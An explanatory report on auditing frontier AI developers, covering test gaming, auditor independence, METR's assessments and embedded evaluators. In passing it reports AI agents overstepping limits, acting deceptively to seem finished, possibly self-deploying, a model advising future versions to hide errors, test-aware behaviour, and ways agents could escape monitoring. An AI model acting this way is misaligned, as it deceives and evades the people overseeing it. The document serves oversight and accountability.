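Confirming the launch claim may require less access than AAL-3 provides. AAL-3 gives auditors full access to both the models' weights and the company's records, but checking launch status mostly requires the records. Since an audit can focus on one area, Northfield could open all its logs and computing records while keeping N7's weights private. That would protect its most valuable secret and probably cost less than a full AAL-3 audit.

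### The Volkswagen problem

A developer may also prepare for the audit in ways that make the result misleading. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed this as the "Volkswagen problem" in the podcast *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised an emissions test and changed the engine's settings. The Environmental Law Institute's *When Cars Lie* explains that this was relatively easy because the test procedures were well known.

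Volkswagen also scored 91 out of 100 in a September 2015 survey of corporate conduct for the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, with full marks for codes of conduct, compliance and anti-corruption. Ten days after celebrating the result, its chief executive apologised for the cheating (Fortune, 2015). An AI auditor who relied mainly on policies and questionnaires could similarly give high marks to a developer that was cheating.

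The comparison applies well to tests of AI models. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (grodino, 2025) points out that if the auditor cannot look inside a model, a company that knows the questions and the scoring method can adjust the model's answers to pass. If a high score triggered legal duties, Northfield could try to avoid them by recognising the auditor's account and giving it a weaker version of N7. It could also suspend its staff's access to N7 during the auditor's visit. Unlike Volkswagen's software, which did what its programmers intended, an AI model might recognise a test and behave differently without anyone at the company having planned it.

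Brundage and colleagues suggest several defences. Auditors should choose their own methods, run tests where the company cannot watch, and get its agreement not to train on the questions. They can include distinctive text in the test material, which would later help show whether a model had trained on it. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an adverse conclusion. Logs from the months before a visit would expose a temporary suspension, unless the company had altered them.

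### Who appoints and pays the auditor

In the most familiar arrangement, which the Illinois law will also use, the company chooses and pays its auditor, so the auditor has a reason to please a client who might hire it again. The auditor has even more reason if it also sells the company consulting. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing.

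Financial and other auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of annual fees. With so few frontier developers, an AI auditor would struggle to stay below those limits. If it worked only for such companies and each paid the same, it would need seven clients to stay under 15% and ten to stay within 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditing may need a higher limit, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of work.

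The proposal also includes standard contracts, public registers of conflicts of interest, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. A lead auditor should hold no direct shares in the company. Other members of the team could hold shares if they disclosed them, because excluding every expert with shares in an AI company might leave too few people.

Insurers, regulators, large customers or an industry-wide levy could pay for audits instead of the developer. Insurers have a financial reason to assess the risk accurately, but they may not care who uses an unreleased model unless their policy covers it. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well these alternatives work and do not choose between them, although they require someone other than the developer to pay at AAL-3. For launch status, the best option looks like a regulator that appoints the auditor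 and pays from a levy on all developers, because the company could not then reward a favourable finding by renewing the auditor's contract.

### Public and private auditors

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, to conduct most audits under public oversight. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and that private auditing avoids giving one institution too much power over AI.

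Stein (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compares nine auditing regimes in other industries and proposes a different division of labour. Stein argues that public bodies should take a direct part in safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that require access to a model's internals. Private firms, overseen by public bodies, may be more efficient at auditing governance and security and at testing models without that access. Stein bases this on the risks of advanced AI, the sensitivity of the information and the high cost of verifying developers' claims.

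Experience in other industries does not clearly favour either government or private auditors. The US aviation regulator let Boeing itself certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. Brundage and colleagues take this partly as evidence that government agencies cannot match private salaries and keep their expertise. But it is also a warning about leaving checks to an industry under commercial pressure, and the auditor that failed to expose Enron's fraud was a private firm.

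Consumer products are a more encouraging example, because they show that private testing can grow very large when buyers and regulators demand it. The safety mark of Underwriters Laboratories, an independent testing organisation, appears on 22 billion products a year. Food safety relies on checks by several parties, so that one may catch what another misses. AI auditing could do the same by having a private firm check the access logs while a government body tests the most dangerous capabilities. This would fit Stein's division, and neither organisation would need to see everything.

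### Internal audit and the shortage of auditors

Some companies have internal auditors who are partly independent of the product teams. Brundage and colleagues think such auditors alone cannot give outsiders credible assurance. At Boeing, for example, some employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, but in internal surveys 39% perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

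Internal auditors could still make an outside audit quicker. At Northfield, they could keep the inventory of models up to date and investigate gaps in the logs as they appear. The outside auditor would then repeat a sample of their checks, as an AAL-2 auditor does with the company's own evaluations.

Finding enough outside auditors is a bigger problem. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. METR had about 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research about 15 to 20, while the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. AI companies also make lucrative job offers to the people best qualified to audit them.

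Brundage told Kahn that "dream teams" could combine people from audit firms, cybersecurity companies, AI safety non-profits and universities. Such teams are realistic for checking launch status, because much of that work is comparing access lists, logs and approvals, which security auditors already know how to do. It will be harder to find people who can get the best performance out of an unfamiliar model. If a law required many audits before enough people had the skills, auditors might rush and do poor work to meet the deadline.

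### False assurance, capture, cost and outdated methods

An audit can do harm if it makes people trust a company more than they should. Financial auditors have long faced an "expectations gap", in which the public believes an audit rules out fraud when the auditor promises much less. Brundage and colleagues respond that every report should state its level, scope and exclusions. This helps careful readers, but a company could still advertise that it had "passed an audit" after three weeks of AAL-1 testing. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. Calling it a review would make the difference clearer.

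Capture is a risk for the whole profession as well as for individual auditors, since they all depend on a few powerful companies for access. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal. The new body could repeat an audit with a second team, fine an auditor or withdraw its accreditation. Many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. The accounting board's inspections have repeatedly raised concerns about box-ticking, so such a body may expose poor work without ending it. AVERI also faces the risk of capture. Brundage writes that no single donor provides most of its money, but also that Anthropic, OpenAI and three other companies have offered it free use of their models.

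The cost is small for the largest developers, although an audit would also take their staff's time. For a start-up, even $300,000 could be a reason not to launch a product. Auditing at a lower level where a mistake would do less harm reduces the burden, and automation may reduce it further.

Standards can take years to change, while AI systems change within months. Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals of an audit fixed, let its methods change, and make each finding lapse when the assumptions behind it no longer hold. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, carry out extra reviews after events such as a training run or an incident, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically. However, nobody has agreed how much a model must change before a finding lapses. The rule for launch status can be simpler, with a finding that N7 is not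 in use lapsing on the day a new group gets access to it.

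## METR's assessment of four companies' internal models

In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. A second exercise, from August to October, covered only Anthropic and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In both exercises, the companies could remove confidential information from what METR published.

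### How the pilot worked

The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Each company also gave METR non-public information on what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its AI was progressing. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their confidential information METR could disclose, METR wrote a single public report on all four, which it published on 19 May, 64 days after the window closed.

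METR also tested the models itself. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists four METR benchmarks, two others, and eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. METR combined the results with published system cards and with incidents that companies had reported to it privately.

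METR had more evidence about Anthropic than about the other companies, because one of its researchers had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. An Anthropic employee had arranged that work separately, and METR added the findings to the report. If the report describes more weaknesses at Anthropic, that may only be because METR looked harder there.

### Whether METR had the strongest models

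METR's executive summary says that each company provided its most capable internal model, but mentions no search of checkpoints or computing records for a stronger one. The claim therefore seems to depend mainly on what the companies told METR. Their answers about internal use and the pace of progress could have exposed a company that carelessly substituted a weaker model, for example if it reported results that the shared model could not match. But a company that wanted to hide a stronger model could have left it out of those answers too.

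Which model is "most capable" also depends on the date. Anthropic first let its staff use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, eight days into the window. If METR had asked for the strongest model in internal use on 20 February and again on 1 March, Anthropic could truthfully have named a different model each time.

METR took some other facts on trust. Its evidence on whether people could rely on the models' written reasoning included the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained this reasoning to look legible. Testers cannot confirm such claims about training from a model's answers.

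At AAL-1, the lowest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues proposed, an auditor relies on the developer's word about which systems exist. The pilot offered about the same assurance about which systems existed, even though METR tested the models extensively. Each company could have improved this with little effort by providing a list of its recent training runs and a signed attestation that no other checkpoint scored higher on named tests.

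### What the pilot found about capability

METR found that AI agents were doing significant engineering work at the companies. Where progress is easy to verify, as in finding software vulnerabilities or making code run faster, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement or an understanding of what an opponent might do. On hard tasks, they also routinely overstepped their limits or acted deceptively to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Their raw success rates, like GPT-5.6 Sol's, could therefore overstate what they could do honestly.

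These findings describe the industry as a whole because METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capability or safety. They show that some internal agents could complete weeks of work, but not whether all four companies had such agents or how far any company's internal model was ahead of its public one.

METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small deployments of themselves without permission, but could not have made them highly robust against a company's efforts to stop them. Given rapid progress, it expected this robustness to increase substantially within months, though the summary gives no common rate of improvement for the four companies.

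### What readers can infer from the terms

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements that required approval for some evaluations. However, METR still needed OpenAI's approval for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published five weeks after the pilot report. Readers can be fairly confident that the pilot's overall conclusions were METR's own, but the companies still had considerable influence over the evidence published with them.

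A company could also leave silently at any point before it approved the disclosure of its non-public information. METR wrote the private reports first, so a company could read the findings about itself and then withdraw. Readers therefore can't tell from the names of the four participants whether another company started and left. Such withdrawals can make the companies in a published report look better than the full group that started. For example, if 20 of 100 companies have a serious problem and half of those 20 leave after reading their private reports, 10 of the remaining 90 have the problem, or 11% instead of 20%.

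Companies that stayed could redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. It stated that, unless the report noted otherwise, the redacted information was not important to those conclusions. This gives useful assurance about risk but weaker assurance about programme capability. For example, a company could have redacted the size of its internal model's lead over its public one, and METR might have had no reason to mention it. If METR anonymised an incident, customers would know that it happened at one of the companies but not which one to question.

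METR gave the companies notice by sending them a draft of the public report a week before publication, and made minor edits to improve accuracy or add information. This probably did little harm. The companies had time to prepare a public response, but they also had a chance to correct mistakes.

More importantly, METR admits that it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions because it depends on good working relationships with the companies. It also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but wanting to preserve a relationship could affect which claims METR considers weak. If the report doesn't criticise a company on some point, that doesn't mean METR found nothing wrong.

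A commenter on METR's post argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which is largely right while audits are voluntary. METR relies on donations and says it accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it access and free use of their models. A company could not punish METR by withholding a fee, but it could refuse to take part next time. METR deserves credit for publishing the terms, because readers can then decide how much weight to give its silence.

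### Assessing a company at intervals

The pilot assessed companies over a fixed period instead of assessing one model when it went on sale. METR considers this much more promising for judging the risk that models act against their developers' wishes, because staff may use a model for months before release. Periodic assessment also covers models that a company never intends to sell, such as Anthropic's Model 2, and a company cannot delay it by postponing a launch.

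Long gaps between assessments would weaken these advantages. Suppose an assessor examines a company for one month in every six and publishes two months after each window closes. If staff start using a new model the day after a window closes, the public might not read about it for eight months. The assessor would also miss any model that staff started and stopped using between windows, unless it asked for records of the whole period. Assessors therefore need to review the logs from between windows and do an extra review when a company starts using a much stronger model.

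METR tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026. Its list of risk assessment exercises includes only one after the pilot, dated August to October. The assessment METR carried out in those months covered a single company.

### The second exercise

METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae, and published the results on 5 November. It had the company's data on training, computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. However, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It therefore relied more on the company's own test results than it had in the pilot.

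| | Pilot, February to March | Second exercise, August to October |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Main subject | Risks from AI agents in internal use | How much AI was speeding up AI research |
| Evidence on internal models | METR's own tests, and information from the companies | Mainly Anthropic's scores, research data and staff interviews |
| What the company could redact | Non-public information about itself | Any non-public information |
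| What METR could disclose about redactions | It noted those it judged highly relevant to its conclusions | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Effect on the public report | No unmarked redaction that METR considered important | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The exercise revealed more about Anthropic's unreleased models than the pilot had. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR also identified a model from 2022 that Anthropic had never released.

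METR understood that Anthropic used different codenames for these models internally. In an audit of launch status, an auditor who searched the serving logs for "Model 3", or asked an engineer about it, might therefore find nothing. The auditor would need the internal names, or hashes of the model files.

### Measuring how much AI speeds up research

In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its argument about automated research. METR thought the staff survey used to support that argument provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge AI's effects on research accurately. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully.

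METR now recommends that companies work with it to answer three questions about internal AI: how to interpret incidents, whether agents could cause serious harm without anyone noticing, and how much AI is speeding up the growth of capabilities. Companies cannot answer the third question with Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, because a company could hand most of its work to AI without improving its models any faster. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how an outsider might approach that question.

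METR first compared the rate of improvement before and after October 2025, using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. Suppose Northfield's models gained 10 points a year on such an index before that date and 19 points in the year after it. The rate would have increased by a factor of 1.9. But if the earlier period was unusually slow and the normal rate was 14 points a year, the factor would be only about 1.4. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The result also depends on which models the assessor includes, as the estimates for Anthropic show.

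| Basis of the estimate | Rate of improvement compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR's main benchmark estimate, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's estimate when it included other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's range across different methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

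METR then looked for causes other than AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Steady growth in computing power may produce steady progress, but its growth would have to speed up to explain why progress sped up.

METR then tentatively estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If this means 80% of the extra progress, and Anthropic is improving at twice its old rate, then without AI's help it would be improving at about 1.2 times its old rate. This estimate is the weakest part of the assessment, because nobody can observe the same company over the same year without AI. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but they are poor evidence for a precise share. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average.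 METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company equally.

Finally, METR looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. It found no evidence of significant limits on algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. However, it was not confident in this finding because its understanding had changed several times during the assessment.

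The evidence for a real acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores is stronger than the evidence for a doubling of useful progress. The index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, and METR says it may exaggerate practical improvement. Researchers also told METR that AI mostly assisted them and did relatively little fully autonomous research, although there were signs that this would soon change.

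Zvi Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but that the internal models make this explanation untenable. This is useful evidence that outsiders saw an incomplete trend. The estimate's change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty in both figures, and it does not show how far Anthropic's best internal model was ahead of its best product.

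### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic had also declined to give METR a few relevant facts, and the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics.

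These limits affect some findings more than others. Readers can at least partly examine the benchmark estimate, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the claim that progress could accelerate further depends heavily on METR's judgement. METR acknowledged that readers have to trust it more than is ideal. Its researchers also disagreed somewhat about the evidence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

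METR's access did expose a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description.

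The public wording was not necessarily false, but it left out how close Anthropic thought it might be to the threshold, and an outsider with only the public report would have had little reason to suspect that the company's own estimate was so close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but also said those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already.

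In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR had complete independence in reaching them. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

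This is a good reason to withhold research methods, but a weaker one to withhold evidence that would not help a competitor. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material is of each kind. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a commercial interest in how investors saw its progress. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, and supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then read the full report without Anthropic having to publish it.

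A second reviewer, independent of METR and bound by the same confidentiality, could also check the redacted evidence and publish only whether it supports the conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that on 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's separate agreement for embedded assessors, announced the next day, lets METR publicly question redactions without revealing the redacted material.

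## Independent assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2026, METR was still assessing Anthropic largely from the company's own figures. That month, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outsiders a much closer view from inside their companies. OpenAI signed its first agreements under this plan on 16 November, but the terms fell well short of the promise.

### The September pledges

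In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed on 12 September that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) during and after training. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. He wanted companies to slow down together, and thought they could verify each other's restraint only with people inside. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access whatever its rivals did. Later in the essay, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he called the evaluators "permanent" and said they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

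Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman endorsed the proposal on X and promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also voiced support, but Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* credits only Altman with adding a commitment.

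Neither pledge defined "employee-like". Access varies a lot between employees, and a company may keep its most secret projects from most of them. But an employee can usually read internal messages, look through documents and ask colleagues questions without getting approval. An assessor with the same freedom could follow up on a chance remark the same day.

### Earlier work inside the companies

Both companies had already let METR in for short periods. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute GovAI, counts METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March as the first embedded assessment of a leading developer. METR found a flaw there that matters for any audit of launch status. By changing a single setting, someone could make Anthropic's system misclassify traffic from internal agents, so that the monitors were much less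 likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. An auditor who was emailed a copy of the logs would have had little chance of noticing that some entries were mislabeled.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They could ask how OpenAI had put together the data they were analysing, and request fuller transcripts when the first set was inadequate. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

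One researcher each from METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes strict terms under which OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers on site and the devices OpenAI lent them stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October. METR and Redwood could not mark where OpenAI had redacted the summary, but it still included findings unfavourable to OpenAI, such as a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

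### Conditions for a credible assessment

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter on 18 September. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

- **Independence.** A developer must not own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on the findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
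- **More than one evaluator.** Several organisations with different expertise should take part, and they should be free to say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact only to protect a short list of interests, such as security and intellectual property, and only within a time limit.
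- **Protection from retaliation.** The company must not sue evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding should survive such conclusions.
- **Access.** Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk candidly with relevant staff one to one.

Charnock and colleagues give more practical detail, listing seven questions that a developer and an evaluator need to settle before they start, with options and a recommendation for each.

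| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; agents' permissions and security controls; alignment | At least these three areas, and more later |
| How do they gather information? | Infrastructure, staff, documents | The same access as employees who do similar work; the company gives a specific reason for any refusal |
| How long does it last? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
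| When does it happen? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after certain events, or unannounced | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms govern it? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protections | Agree on all of these in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, the fact of the review, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, noting any redaction that affects the conclusions |
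| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or another oversight body, the government | A named senior employee, then the board; the government if other bodies fail to act |

The three recommended areas do not include a search for undeclared models. The first comes close, because an evaluator checking whether monitoring covers all important agent activity has to find out what activity there is, including which models are doing it.

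Developers reasonably object that an outsider in the building may overhear secrets unrelated to the assessment and later take a job with a rival. Charnock and colleagues suggest separate rooms, company-owned devices and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners already have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. With strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could pose less of this risk than an employee, who may be able to move straight to a rival.

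Legal risk is harder to remove. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI evaluator's notes could end up in court the same way. A company that refuses all assessments avoids this risk, so a voluntary system puts more open companies at a disadvantage. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before publication, as METR's pilot allowed. A right to publish a reply is a better protection, because readers still see the findings.

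### How Apollo tests a company's claims

Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model is not enough to detect scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers. It proposes "training-run assessments", which also examine checkpoints from earlier in training, the tasks and rewards the developer used, and how the developer responded to warning signs. If a model has learned to hide an aim, final tests may miss it, but earlier checkpoints might reveal it.

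At OpenAI, Apollo will start from four claims and look for evidence against each. Mowshowitz reproduces them:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against its developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while staff were using them.
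4. If a model did reason about subversion, someone could detect it.

The claims support each other. If Apollo finds no attempts at subversion in the records of internal use, that is good news only if the fourth claim holds, because otherwise attempts could have gone unnoticed. One specific reason to examine the first claim is that, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during its training that advised future versions to hide errors from users.

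This method suits a transparency audit because it tests claims that are precise enough to be shown false. Apollo could use it to test a claim that is not among the four OpenAI agreed to, such as "No model other than those on this list did real work for staff in October."

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how to evaluate AI, and Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The table combines the terms reported by Mowshowitz, UA.News, Mother Jones and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. A dash marks a point that these accounts do not cover.

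| | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Test the four claims about subversion | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitor and debug training runs |
| Duration | — | Four months | Six weeks; about eight more planned for early 2027 | — |
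| Staff | — | Six | — | — |
| Access | A sample of the run's checkpoints, its records of training and tests, and its monitoring records | Selected models and checkpoints, some unreleased; relevant code, training data and test results; monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Selected models, some unreleased; alignment tests and results; safety documents | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software |
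| Who they may interview | — | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | — |
| What OpenAI may keep from the public | Confidential information | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential information, and all results about models used only internally | Confidential information |
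| Planned reports | Findings | Two, one on training incentives and one on tests, internal deployment and detectability | Findings | Findings as the work continues, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's project is far larger than the Hugging Face investigation. Six people working full time for four months is about 500 person-days, compared with 18 for the three people who spent six days on site at Hugging Face. Apollo had not said when it would start. Even if Apollo and Transluce had both started on the day of the announcement, Transluce's six weeks would have run to the end of December and Apollo's four months to mid-March 2027, so neither could have finished by early December.

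OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a broader test of the company's monitors, but they still have to settle its scope.

Assessors' right to publish has improved in one respect. In October 2025, METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether criminals could retrain its open model gpt-oss for dangerous uses, and had to submit its post to the company for approval (METR, 2025). Apollo can now publish its conclusions even if OpenAI dislikes them, and can explain how redactions affect those conclusions. But OpenAI can remove the evidence behind a conclusion, in which case readers can't check it for themselves.

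### The attestation rule

Apollo has agreed not to publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a team turned off monitoring for one weekend in October. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records and, if it found one, report it without an attestation from OpenAI. If Apollo could not access those records, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI confirmed it, OpenAI would be accountable for that formal statement. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could not report what the engineer had said, but it could report that it had asked for an attestation about monitoring, had not received one, and therefore could not rule out unmonitored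 use.

The rule has a sensible purpose, since engineers can be wrong about projects they know only partly, and an auditor should not publish a rumour. The option to report a refusal is also valuable because it stops OpenAI from avoiding a question by ignoring it. However, readers will learn much from a refusal only if OpenAI usually agrees to attest. If its lawyers refuse most requests as a precaution, readers won't be able to tell whether a refusal hides a serious problem or a harmless one.

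The rule may also discourage people from talking. When Apollo asks for an attestation, it tells OpenAI what it has heard, and managers may be able to guess the source. A better rule would let Apollo send such requests to a board committee instead of the managers responsible for the work.

### The gap between the pledge and the agreements

The main complaint about the agreements is that OpenAI controls whom the assessors meet and what they can look for. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none has access to OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that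 OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the assessors' teams.

The scopes are also narrow. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's task is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Mowshowitz observes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments, the first job Amodei had given evaluators. He considers the projects worthwhile and the partners credible, but thinks they do not fulfil Altman's pledge.

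Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI agree that the company is retreating from the pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back quietly. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason for the firings was that the three had improperly shared information while working with outsiders on safety. They have an obvious grievance, but the published terms support their main point. Justified or not, the firings give other employees a reason to be careful around an assessor.

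OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that the attestation process gives them a way to use what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI listed source code, training data and monitoring systems among the resources that assessors may receive.

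This reply is a fair defence of a pilot. Few outsiders have ever seen a leading developer's training records, and a focused team may find more in them than one with a vague brief to look at everything. But it does not address the complaint about the pledge. Altman promised employee-like access without describing it as a distant goal, and a right to ask for permission to speak to someone is not employee-like access. OpenAI could have called the November agreements a first step towards the September promise, but it linked them to a different commitment, the White House Accord.

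### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic named its first evaluator six days after Amodei's essay. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could watch models during training, follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and deploys them, and speak directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged that many details were undecided, including what evaluators should see and how they should report it.

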